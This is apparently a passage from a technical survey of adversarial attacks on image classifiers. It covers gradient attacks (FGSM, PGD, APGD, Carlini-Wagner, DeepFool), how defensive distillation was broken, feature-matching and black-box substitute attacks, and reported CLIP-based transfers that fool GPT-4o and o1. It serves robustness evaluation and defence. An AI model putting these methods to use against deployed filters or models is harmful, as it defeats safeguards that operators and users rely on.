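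FGSM can nonetheless work with an inaccurate gradient, because it uses only the signs. If an attacker gets 60% of the signs right for the classifier with 3,072 weights, the wrong 40% cancel part of the effect, leaving 20% of the 1.93 that entirely correct signs achieve, or 0.39. That is still eleven times what random signs achieve. Carlini and Wagner followed the target class's logit along the line from each of 1,000 original pictures to its adversarial version and found that it rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. This seems to contradict Sotoudeh and Thakur, but the explanation may again be that a sum over thousands of values can rise steadily even while the individual slopes change a great deal.

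Many tiny changes do add up in deep networks, as the argument claims, but a single gradient does not describe the network across the whole perturbation budget. A tester who runs only FGSM therefore learns how the classifier handles a rough guess at the worst perturbation.

### A step size that adjusts itself

PGD's weak point is its fixed step size, which the tester has to choose in advance. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD's loss stops rising after a few iterations unless the step is extremely small, and that such small steps don't give better final results. Running PGD for 1,000 iterations instead of 100 may therefore add nothing to a test.

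Their replacement, Auto-PGD or APGD, asks the tester only for the number of iterations. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the permitted region from side to side. Each move combines three quarters of the new gradient step with one quarter of the previous move, which stops the early steps from swinging about too wildly. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step is halved if either of these conditions holds:

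- Fewer than 75% of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far hasn't improved since.

After halving the step, APGD restarts from the best point it has found. The long first stretch of iterations lets it explore, and the shorter ones later refine the result. APGD also returns its best point at the end. Cinà and colleagues note that many attack programs instead return the last point they reached, which may be worse than an earlier one.

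On models adversarially trained by Mądry's group and by a second method, APGD reached a higher loss than PGD did with any of seven step sizes. Croce and Hein then compared it with six versions of PGD on 43 defended models, using three losses. With cross-entropy, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the models on which it did worse had masked gradients, and on those, PGD with a constant step of 2ε did best.

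The table gives the average robust accuracy over all 43 models. A lower figure means a stronger attack. The PGD column reports results for the version that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit difference | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing PGD with APGD lowers the average by one or two percentage points, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowers it by more than four.

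### Which loss to raise

Cross-entropy is the obvious choice of loss because training already uses it, but its gradient becomes small when the classifier is nearly certain of the true class. The gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The true class has weight *p* − 1, where *p* is its probability, and every other class has its own probability as its weight. When *p* is close to 1, all of these weights are close to zero.

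Suppose a classifier gives three classes logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. That class has a probability of 0.87, so its logit has a weight of −0.13 in the gradient, and the attack has a direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by 100 keeps their order, so the classifier makes the same decisions and is exactly as robust as before. But the wrong classes now have probabilities of about 10 to the power of −87 or less. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10 to the power of −45, so the computer rounds these probabilities to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, and an attack that follows it stays at its starting point.

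The two alternatives work with the logits themselves. Writing *z* for a logit and *y* for the true class, and listing the logits from largest to smallest as *z*₍₁₎, *z*₍₂₎, *z*₍₃₎ and so on, the three losses are:

| Loss | Formula | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 500, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −*z*ᵧ + log of the sum of all *e*ᶻ | 0.143 | 0, with zero gradient |
| Logit difference | largest wrong *z* − *z*ᵧ | −2 | −200 |
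| DLR | (largest wrong *z* − *z*ᵧ) ÷ (*z*₍₁₎ − *z*₍₃₎) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The logit difference becomes positive exactly when the decision is wrong, so raising it directly serves the attacker's goal. Its size still depends on the scale of the logits. This barely affects an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, but Croce and Hein point out that a sufficiently extreme scale could still mask the gradient. Their own loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), removes the dependence on scale by dividing the logit difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. In their model-by-model comparison, the logit difference was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. The choice of loss made little difference on models trained for ℓ2 robustness.

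The DLR loss uses the third-largest logit, so it can't be used on a detector with only two classes, such as harmless and malicious files. The logit difference is the natural choice there. The targeted version of DLR needs at least four classes because it also uses the fourth-largest logit.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the defect of cross-entropy on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 iterations of PGD after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without the division, almost every entry in the gradient was zero and PGD was largely ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. A tester can check this with one line of code. Division won't help if the logits are flat, for instance because the software rounds the pixel values before they reach the network. No choice of loss can fix that, since all three losses depend on the slopes of the logits.

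### DeepFool and the distance to the boundary

FGSM, BIM, PGD and APGD are all fixed-budget attacks, whereas DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with the linear case, where the answer is a formula. If *f*(*x*) is the score of a two-class classifier and *w* its weights, the boundary is flat and the shortest way to it is a straight line at right angles:

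*δ* = −*f*(*x*) · *w* ÷ ‖*w*‖₂²

In the example with 3,072 weights of ±0.02, ‖*w*‖₂² is 1.23. A picture with a score of 1 reaches the boundary when each value changes by 0.0163, a little more than four of the 255 steps in an 8-bit file. The ℓ2 length of that change is 0.90. An attacker therefore can't change the decision within the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but can within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which is nearly twice the change needed.

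A deep network has a curved boundary, so DeepFool applies the formula repeatedly:

1. At the current point, compute the gradient of every class's logit.
2. For each wrong class, divide its logit's distance from the original class's logit by the length of the difference between their gradients. This estimates how far away that class's boundary is.
3. Step to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
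4. Stop if the decision has changed, and otherwise start again from the new point.

The result tends to land on the boundary, so the attack enlarges the whole perturbation by 2% to push it across. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the attack usually needs fewer than three rounds. It has no step size or penalty to tune, but it is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible perturbation. As published, it is also untargeted, and each round needs a gradient for every class it considers, which takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000 classes.

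On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the picture's ℓ2 norm, against 4.7% for FGSM. Measuring in ℓ2 favours DeepFool, because FGSM is designed for ℓ∞ and changes every value by the full amount allowed. The researchers also gave FGSM one ε for all pictures, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, while DeepFool found a separate distance for each. When they measured both attacks in ℓ∞, on four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were only two to three times as large as DeepFool's. DeepFool's improvement on the slower optimisation that Szegedy and colleagues had used is more impressive. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations in 1.1 seconds per picture instead of more than 50.

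Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also show that measuring robustness with a crude attack can be misleading. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool after each pass through the data. The FGSM measurements exaggerated the effect of the extra training and failed to show a loss of robustness after the first pass that DeepFool detected.

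### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went after the same minimum but were willing to spend far more computation on it. Their attack is targeted. A condition such as "the decision must be *t*" gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimised a sum:

‖*δ*‖₂² + *c* · *f*(*x* + *δ*), where *f*(*x*′) = max(largest logit other than *t* − logit of *t*, −κ)

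The penalty *f* falls as the target class's score approaches the highest score among the other classes. With κ = 0, it reaches zero when the two scores are equal, and from then on only the length of the perturbation matters. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ, which gives a more confident wrong decision but requires a larger change.

Clipping the pixel values to the valid range after every step can disrupt optimisers that use information from earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner avoided clipping with a change of variables. They set each value of the altered picture to ½(tanh(*w*) + 1) and had the optimiser adjust *w*. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every *w* gives a valid pixel value.

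The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the optimiser leaves the picture almost unchanged and the attack fails. If it is too large, the optimiser moves quickly to the target class and the distance term has little effect. In tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with *c* below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations than necessary. The best choice was usually the smallest *c* that works, which differs from picture to picture, so the attack searches for it by repeatedly halving an interval. The comparison of penalties used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, or 200,000 gradient computations per picture.

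Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on 1,000 MNIST cases. With random target classes and the change of variables, the logit difference always succeeded, at an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but at an average distance of 4.35. Three penalties that used the softmax probabilities directly succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases. The explanation is again saturation. The average slope of the cross-entropy penalty was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original picture and about one half at the nearest adversarial example, which is some 500,000 times steeper. A *c* large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large once the search has left the area around the original picture.

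An ℓ∞ version needs a different distance term, because an optimiser that minimises the ℓ∞ norm directly shrinks the largest change while another grows past it, then alternates between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% after each success. For ℓ0, they ran the ℓ2 attack, froze the pixel that contributed least, and repeated this until the attack failed.

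On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 attack reached the nearest wrong class at an average distance of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, the averages were 0.32 and 0.91. The ℓ∞ attack could make Inception v3 give even the label it had considered least likely, in every case, with an average change of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. Both attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

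Rounding can undo perturbations this small, because the optimiser works with real numbers while an 8-bit image file stores only whole-number values. Carlini and Wagner rounded every result before counting it as a success and, where necessary, repaired it by changing single values one step at a time. A tester who measures success before saving the image may count adversarial examples that no longer work once saved.

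### How defensive distillation failed

Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues had proposed and which was then one of the few defences that seemed to offer strong protection. The developer first trains a network with all logits divided by a "temperature" *T* before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. That network then labels the training pictures with its probabilities instead of single classes. The developer trains a second network of the same design on these labels, still at temperature *T*, and resets *T* to 1 when the second network goes into use.

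The published evidence looked strong. It relied on JSMA, an attack that uses gradients to choose pairs of pixels to change. On MNIST, JSMA's success rate fell from 91% at *T* = 1 to 24% at *T* = 5 and 0.5% at *T* = 100.

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence with the same network designs and training settings, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at *T* = 100. A network that learns to give sensible probabilities after its logits are divided by 100 learns logits about 100 times as large. The absolute values of an undistilled network's logits added up to 5.8 on average, and those of the distilled network to 482. Without the division, the softmax saturated and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounded to zero, as in the example with logits of 500, 300 and 100. Older attacks failed because they had no gradient to follow. Dividing the logits by *T* again was enough to make the optimisation method of Szegedy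 and colleagues work.

The new attack used logits, so it didn't need this repair. It succeeded on every picture in all three norms. With distillation, the average ℓ2 distance to a random target class was 2.2 on MNIST and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.76 and 0.33 without it. Carlini and Wagner say distillation adds almost no value. The CIFAR-10 distance did grow by about 80%, but the changes remained hard to see.

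They also repeated the temperature experiment, and JSMA's success rate again dropped as *T* rose. The distance their own attack found had a correlation of −0.05 with temperature, so raising *T* had made the older attack fail more often without moving the decision boundary away from the pictures.

A second test needed no gradients from the defended network. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, raising κ so that it misclassified them confidently, and then tried them on the distilled network. Nearly all of them worked at κ = 40, although κ = 20 had been enough between two ordinary networks. FGSM still failed against the distilled network after the logits had been divided by *T*, and Carlini and Wagner write that they can't explain why.

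### Faster searches for the smallest change

Most of the computation in the Carlini-Wagner attack goes into searching for *c*, because each new value restarts the whole optimisation. Later minimum-norm attacks drop the penalty and adjust the permitted distance during the optimisation.

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduced DDN, an ℓ2 attack in which the gradient decides only the direction of the perturbation and a simple rule decides its length. If the current picture fools the classifier, the next perturbation is shorter by a small factor, such as 5%, and otherwise it is longer by the same factor. The picture moves back and forth across the decision boundary while the gradient steers it towards a part of the boundary closer to the original picture, and the attack keeps the shortest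 successful perturbation. Rony and colleagues obtained distances comparable to those of the Carlini-Wagner attack in as few as 100 iterations, which made minimum-norm attacks fast enough to use during adversarial training.

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends the approach to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), a paper on tuning FMN's settings, the attack starts from the original picture with no limit on the distance and then alternates between two steps. One step adjusts the limit ε, lowering it for as long as the picture fools the classifier. The other follows the gradient towards a wrong decision and projects the result back within ε, as PGD does. FMN can be thought of as PGD with a limit that shrinks until the attack only just succeeds. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) reports smaller perturbations and shorter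 running times than earlier ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, and results about level with the best ℓ2 attacks. Unlike some rival attacks, FMN doesn't need to start from a picture that is already misclassified.

ℓ0 is the hardest norm for methods of this kind. The number of changed values jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. σ-zero, an attack from 2024, replaces the count with a smooth sum in which a change of *δ* counts as *δ*² ÷ (*δ*² + σ), with σ a small constant. If σ is 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, almost a full unit, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack can then lower the approximate count and the logit difference together by following a gradient. After each step it resets the smallest changes to exactly zero, using a threshold that rises while the picture fools the classifier and falls when it doesn't. Without this reset, the result would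 contain thousands of tiny changes, each of which counts in full under the real ℓ0 norm.

### Cheaper gradients and flatter ones

Even FGSM has to run the network backwards once per input. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) removes that step by predicting the gradient from the network's internal activations. On language models, this increased the number of successful attacks per second by 532%, although the success rate was lower.

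Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, used trial and error to train image classifiers that are harder to attack by following gradients. During training, the network draws a label at random according to its own probabilities and receives a reward if the label is right. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained in the ordinary way was 5% accurate under PGD. The same network trained with rewards was 56% accurate under PGD, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was only 2 to 3 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

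Zou and colleagues traced the difference to the reward-trained network's gradients, which were smaller and changed direction sharply from point to point, so each PGD step was a poor guide to the next. They then ran the kind of check that Carlini and Wagner had used on distillation. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network transferred to the reward-trained one and lowered its accuracy substantially. The 56% figure therefore reflects PGD's limitations more than the distance between the pictures and the decision boundary.

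Reward training worked better when combined with adversarial training. Under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, a network trained both ways kept 36.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 24.87% for one with ordinary adversarial training. Zou and colleagues report that the combination also did better under AutoAttack, transferred examples and an attack that uses only the classifier's answers. The APGD figure would prove little alone, because cross-entropy is the loss most likely to give misleading results when gradients are weak.

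## Giving two different images the same decision

An attacker who wants two different images to get the same label can use a targeted attack, for instance by running PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack on a photograph of a garden until the classifier labels it "goldfish". This doesn't require a picture of a goldfish, because the attack optimizes only for the label.

### Why a chosen label takes more change

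Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to attacking every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. The untargeted distance is therefore the smallest of the distances to the wrong classes, and the distance to a particular target can rank anywhere among them.

DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary between two classes by dividing the gap between their logits by the length of the difference between the logits' gradients. Suppose a photograph of a Norfolk terrier has logits of 9 for Norfolk terrier, 8 for Norwich terrier and 1 for goldfish, and the gradient for Norfolk terrier differs from each of the other two by a vector of length 4. The estimated distance is then 0.25 to the boundary with Norwich terrier and 2 to the boundary with goldfish, eight times as far. Even moving the image that far may not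 get it classified as a goldfish, because the goldfish logit must also be higher than that of every other class, and the logit for Norwich terrier may have risen on the way.

Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for the easiest target, the hardest target and a random one. On CIFAR-10, their ℓ2 attack reached an average distance of 0.17 for the easiest target and 0.33 for a random one. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but they tried only 100 random targets per image, so their easiest-target figures there probably overstate the smallest possible change.

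A targeted attack can also produce a weak match. If it stops as soon as the label changes, the altered garden picture may have a logit of 5.1 for goldfish and 5.0 for greenhouse, while a photo of a real goldfish might have 15 and 2. Software can't tell the two pictures apart unless it reads the scores as well as the label.

### Matching the features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, set a harder goal. They start with two photographs, a source *s* that the result must look like and a guide *g* that it must imitate inside the network. With φₖ for the list of activations at layer *k*, the attack looks for an image *x*′ that solves this problem:

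minimise ‖φₖ(*x*′) − φₖ(*g*)‖₂² subject to ‖*x*′ − *s*‖∞ ≤ ε

The formula does not include the class label. The distance between activations has a gradient with respect to every pixel, so any gradient method that stays within the budget can reduce it. Sabour and colleagues used a version of the optimiser that Szegedy's group had used, and set ε to 10/255, two and a half times the usual ImageNet budget. They describe the distortion as negligible.

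Their main network, CaffeNet, reduces 154,587 pixel values to 4,096 numbers at a layer called FC7, and the next layer computes the logits from those numbers. When they matched FC7 for 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, CaffeNet assigned the guide's label in 95% of cases and never the source's. Other networks assigned the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

The altered image's activations also came close to the guide's. At ε = 10/255, the average distance between them at FC7 was 12% of the original distance between source and guide. At ε = 5/255, it was 32%. In 71% to 91% of pairs, depending on the network, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among real photographs.

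If two images have identical activations at one layer, they also have identical activations at every later layer, because the later layers compute only from that layer's output. If the altered garden and the goldfish match exactly at FC7, they therefore have identical logits and probabilities. A nearest-neighbour search, a second classifier or a perceptual hash that starts from the FC7 activations will also give the same result for both images.

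An approximate match can be enough for CaffeNet to classify the altered garden as a goldfish. CaffeNet's final layer is linear, so goldfish's lead over another class is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers plus a constant. If that lead is 10 for the real goldfish image, the two classes' weights differ by a vector of length 1.5, and the altered garden's numbers are within a distance of 4 of the real goldfish's, then goldfish's lead for the altered garden is at least 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4.

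Many different activations lead to the label "goldfish", so an attack that targets only the label need not produce those of a real goldfish. Sabour and colleagues checked which units were active before and after each kind of attack. After an attack on the label, the image still shared 39% of its active units at layer FC7 with the source, compared with 12% after feature matching. A statistical model fitted to real photographs near the guide also described the feature-matched images well, while a similar model described the label-only images badly. A detector that looks for unusual activations would therefore have more trouble with feature matching.

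The match doesn't extend to earlier layers. When the researchers reconstructed pictures from the activations, those from early layers still resembled the source, and only those from later layers resembled the guide. The match also doesn't carry over reliably to other networks, which misclassified 54% of the altered images on average but usually didn't give them the guide's label. The method also failed on some small pictures and handwritten digits unless the allowed change was so large that traces of the guide became visible.

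Two further experiments investigated the cause. One replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source. Images optimised against the approximation stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide, while the real attack, given a large enough budget, at least halved the distance, even at an early layer. Near-linearity therefore explains these images poorly. The other experiment replaced CaffeNet's trained weights with random orthonormal ones. At ε = 10/255, the average remaining distance at FC7 was again 12%. An untrained network is just as easy to manipulate in this way, which suggests that the architecture is at least partly responsible.

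### Confident labels for meaningless images

A confident match is much easier to find if the attacker doesn't care what the picture looks like. Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary search that altered images at random and kept the highest-scoring image so far for each class. One version changed pixels independently and produced images resembling television static. The other generated each image from a small network that turned pixel coordinates into colours, which tends to give symmetrical and repeated patterns.

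On AlexNet, patterned images reached a median confidence of 88.11% over the 1,000 ImageNet classes after 5,000 rounds. Static reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although it passed 99% for 45 classes. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, but they often got images containing a feature of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or orange on blue for a starfish. Erasing some copies of a repeated element often lowered the confidence a little, so the repetition had helped to raise it.

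Their explanation is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes, and that photographs fill a tiny part of the space those boundaries divide. A point can lie deep inside the goldfish region, and so get a high score, without being near any photograph of a goldfish. A model that also estimated how likely an image is to occur could discount such scores.

Newer networks have the same weakness. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiments on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer, and added a simpler attack. SPOOF starts from a black picture, changes one randomly chosen colour value at random, and keeps the change if the target's score rises. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence on ResNet-50 was 98.02%, with 1.25% of the pixels changed. ViT-B/16 reached 99.61% and was the easiest of the three to fool.

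Developers can try to fix this by adding an extra class for fooling images and retraining, but the results depend on the classifier and the attack. In Nguyen's experiments, this did not help a digit classifier, even after 15 rounds of new images and retraining, but on ImageNet it cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Gupta and colleagues found that retraining ResNet-50 reduced median confidence on the evolved static from 79.51% to 2.60%, but SPOOF still reached 99.72% when given three times as many attempts as before.

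A classifier that compares pictures with any text can match one image to many labels. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger (2023) produced images that each scored highly for many unrelated captions on CLIP, a model that rates how well pictures fit captions. Images optimised for a few captions also scored well on many related captions not used in the optimisation.

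### Changing the content and keeping the decision

An attacker can also start with a picture of a goldfish, keep the classifier's decision and change what a person sees. Jacobsen and colleagues made their pictures with identical probabilities without a search, because they had built a network that can run backwards. The network outputs as many numbers as it receives and loses no information. The classifier uses only the first 1,000 outputs, which are the logits. The researchers combined the logits of one photograph with the unused outputs of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture had exactly the logits of the first photograph but looked like the second, which showed that the unused outputs held almost everything a person would recognise.

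They trace the fault to cross-entropy training, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but does not encourage it to use the rest. To show this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, at a position that indicated the class. A standard network learned to classify these digits without error. When the researchers removed the pixel from the test images, it got 73.8% of them wrong, even though the digits were intact. They then changed the training of their reversible network so that it was penalised whenever a second classifier could predict the label from the outputs not used for classification. Its error on the same test fell from 57.1% to 34.7%, which is still high for digits that any person could read.

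*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) sets a minimum on the change to an image instead of the usual maximum. The attack must change the image by at least a stated ℓ2 distance while the classifier keeps its correct decision. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 still gave every picture its original label at a distance of 16, with a confidence of about 1. Five volunteers recognised 85% of the clean pictures but 8% of the altered ones, and chose "cannot tell" for 83% of the altered ones. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy under PGD kept its original label just as reliably.

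The study had only five volunteers, and only 12 judgements at the largest distance, but a drop that large is hard to explain by chance. What counts as an error is less clear. Random noise of the same size made the pictures just as unrecognisable to the volunteers, and a picture that looks like coloured noise has no correct label. The classifier was wrong to be confident about such pictures, and it had no option to answer "none of these".

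### How robustness can cause the opposite error

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter definition. The change to the image must stay within a size limit, the classifier must keep its decision, and people must see a different class rather than an unrecognizable image. Without the size limit, any 3 that the classifier misreads as an 8 would count as an altered 8.

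A classifier can be robust to small perturbations and still make this kind of error. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input. It is useless, but perfectly robust, because no perturbation can change its decision. A less extreme example is a digit classifier that first turns pixels below 0.5 black and pixels above 0.5 white. This step removes most small changes, which makes the classifier very robust under ℓ∞. But it also removes strokes drawn in a grey of 0.49, so a picture that people read as a 4 can become identical to a 1.

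The general argument depends on the mismatch between norms and human judgement. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall. Moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels off and 20 on, for an ℓ2 distance of √40, or 6.3. Adding a bar of eight pixels at the top turns it into a 7, at a distance of √8, or 2.8. A classifier whose decision stays the same only for changes smaller than 2.8 may still misread the shifted 1. If the limit is raised to 6.4, or to any value large enough to include the shift, the classifier reads the shifted 1 correctly but must also call the 7 a 1.

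A better distance measure would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as perfect classification. With a perfect measure, every image would be closer to images of its own class than to images of any other class, so a program could label any image by comparing it with one example of each class.

They tested the argument on MNIST. For each digit, their program found the nearest training digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to look more like it, within the budget. The program didn't use a classifier, so the same images could be used to test any classifier. Forty people then labelled the results. When the program changed about 26 of the 784 pixels, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit in 55 of 100 cases. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, which lets every pixel change by up to that amount,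 they did so in 21 of 100.

The table shows how often three networks gave the new label that people gave, counting only images that had changed people's answers.

| Network | After changing a few pixels (ℓ0) | After ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% |
| PGD training, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% |
| PGD training, ℓ2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% |

The 0% matters most because those images lie within the budget the network was trained for. The other figures for the defended networks come from images outside their budgets, so they reflect a side effect and do not count as breaks. The samples are small, but in a separate series of networks, agreement also fell as the training budget rose.

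One of the models had a certificate, a mathematical proof that its label for at least 87% of test digits is correct and stays the same under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit. People saw a different digit in 88% of the edited images, and the model agreed with people on only 12%. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label even when the edit has made that label wrong.

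Such a network can still do well on ordinary tests because MNIST contains neat, centred digits and hardly any of the in-between shapes that would reveal its errors. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST and still works after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, though it would be a bad clue for handwriting in general.

### Where the trade-off stops

The argument forces an error only when the budget is large enough to change what people see. MNIST budgets of 0.3 or 0.4 are large enough, but the usual budgets for photographs are much smaller. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, over six times the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0. A budget of 3.0 allows 36 colour values, or 12 whole pixels, to change by 0.5 each, which is enough to erase only a very small object. On CIFAR-10, they cite evidence that ℓ∞ changes of 32/255 can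 turn one class into another, but most tests use 8/255.

On MNIST, even networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended network did, which is a stronger result than the argument requires. Also training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but at large budgets those networks still did worse than the undefended one. It is not known whether small budgets have a similar effect on photographs. Borji's experiment can't settle this because his attack succeeded every time on the undefended network too, so adversarial training could not have raised the success rate.

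Adversarial training also helps against the altered garden. If a classifier keeps its decision for every change of up to 4/255, no change of that size can make it classify the garden as "goldfish". The trade-off concerns pictures whose content has changed. Even for these, adversarial training may make it harder to produce nearly equal logits. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and others, who found it hard to construct such matches between images with different content on robust models. A developer worried about feature matching therefore has reason to try adversarial training.

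### Robust classifiers and human categories

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust ImageNet classifiers have the same category boundaries as people. They took four classifiers trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of them labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "garbage truck". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

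Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time. The average over the four classifiers had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers in each trial always gave opposite answers and so exactly one of them matched the participant. One classifier could still have matched people far more often than the others, but none did.

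Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues stress that this is not a failure of robustness as the classifiers' developers defined it, because the pictures were not small alterations of photographs. The study included no ordinarily trained classifiers, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training moved the boundaries towards or away from human judgement. Among the 17, classifiers with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree significantly more with people, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest link.

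## Attacking a classifier through its answers alone

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack need the classifier's weights. Someone who can only upload pictures to a filter has to work from the returned scores or labels, or from a substitute model. Whether an outsider could carry out an attack depends largely on how many queries it takes.

### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a network whose design and weights they didn't know. They uploaded MNIST's training digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on them automatically and then returned only labels. Playing the attacker, they set those digits aside and trained a network of their own to imitate MetaMind's:

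1. Collect a few typical pictures. In one run, the researchers wrote 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad.
2. Ask the target for the label of each picture.
3. Train the substitute on those labels.
4. For each picture, find the gradient of the substitute's score for that label, move every pixel value by 0.1 according to the gradient's sign, and add the result to the collection.
5. Go back to step 2.

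Step 4 produces pictures in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so their labels help locate the target's boundaries. When the researchers tried random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. Each round doubles the collection, so six rounds turned the 100 digits into 6,400 pictures. An attacker can slow this growth by making new pictures from only a random selection of the collection in later rounds. Three doublings followed by three rounds of 400 new pictures would take 2,000 labels.

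The substitute that started from handwritten digits got only 67% of MNIST's test digits right, but MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the FGSM examples made using the substitute at an ε of 0.3. For a substitute that started from 150 MNIST test digits, the figure was 84.24%. About 5 percentage points of either figure may be mistakes the network would have made anyway, since its accuracy on unaltered images was 94.97%. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, the least accurate of three substitutes produced examples that transferred about as well as those of the other two.

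The substitute doesn't have to be the same kind of model as the target. Papernot and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear method, to attack models hosted by Amazon and Google, and the models misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression can both substitute for every type of model tested except decision trees. Papernot and colleagues say the substitute's architecture has a limited effect, but across nine designs, their transfer rates to a digit classifier at an ε of 0.4 ranged from 43% to 76%. The best result came from an exact copy of the target's design.

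An attacker who doesn't know the classifier's design can attack several substitutes at once by adding up their losses. A perturbation that fools five different networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) cites earlier work in which attacks using such ensembles succeeded up to 100% of the time in certain settings.

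Attackers can now often skip training their own model, because capable models are free to download. CLIP is a popular choice because its image encoder has learned from a very wide range of pictures. The attack resembles Sabour and colleagues' feature matching, but it matches one picture's features to another's in several CLIP models at once. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li and others, 2025) reports success rates above 90% with this approach against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. These systems describe pictures in words, so an attack counted as a success when the description fitted the other picture.

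### Why adversarial examples transfer, and when they don't

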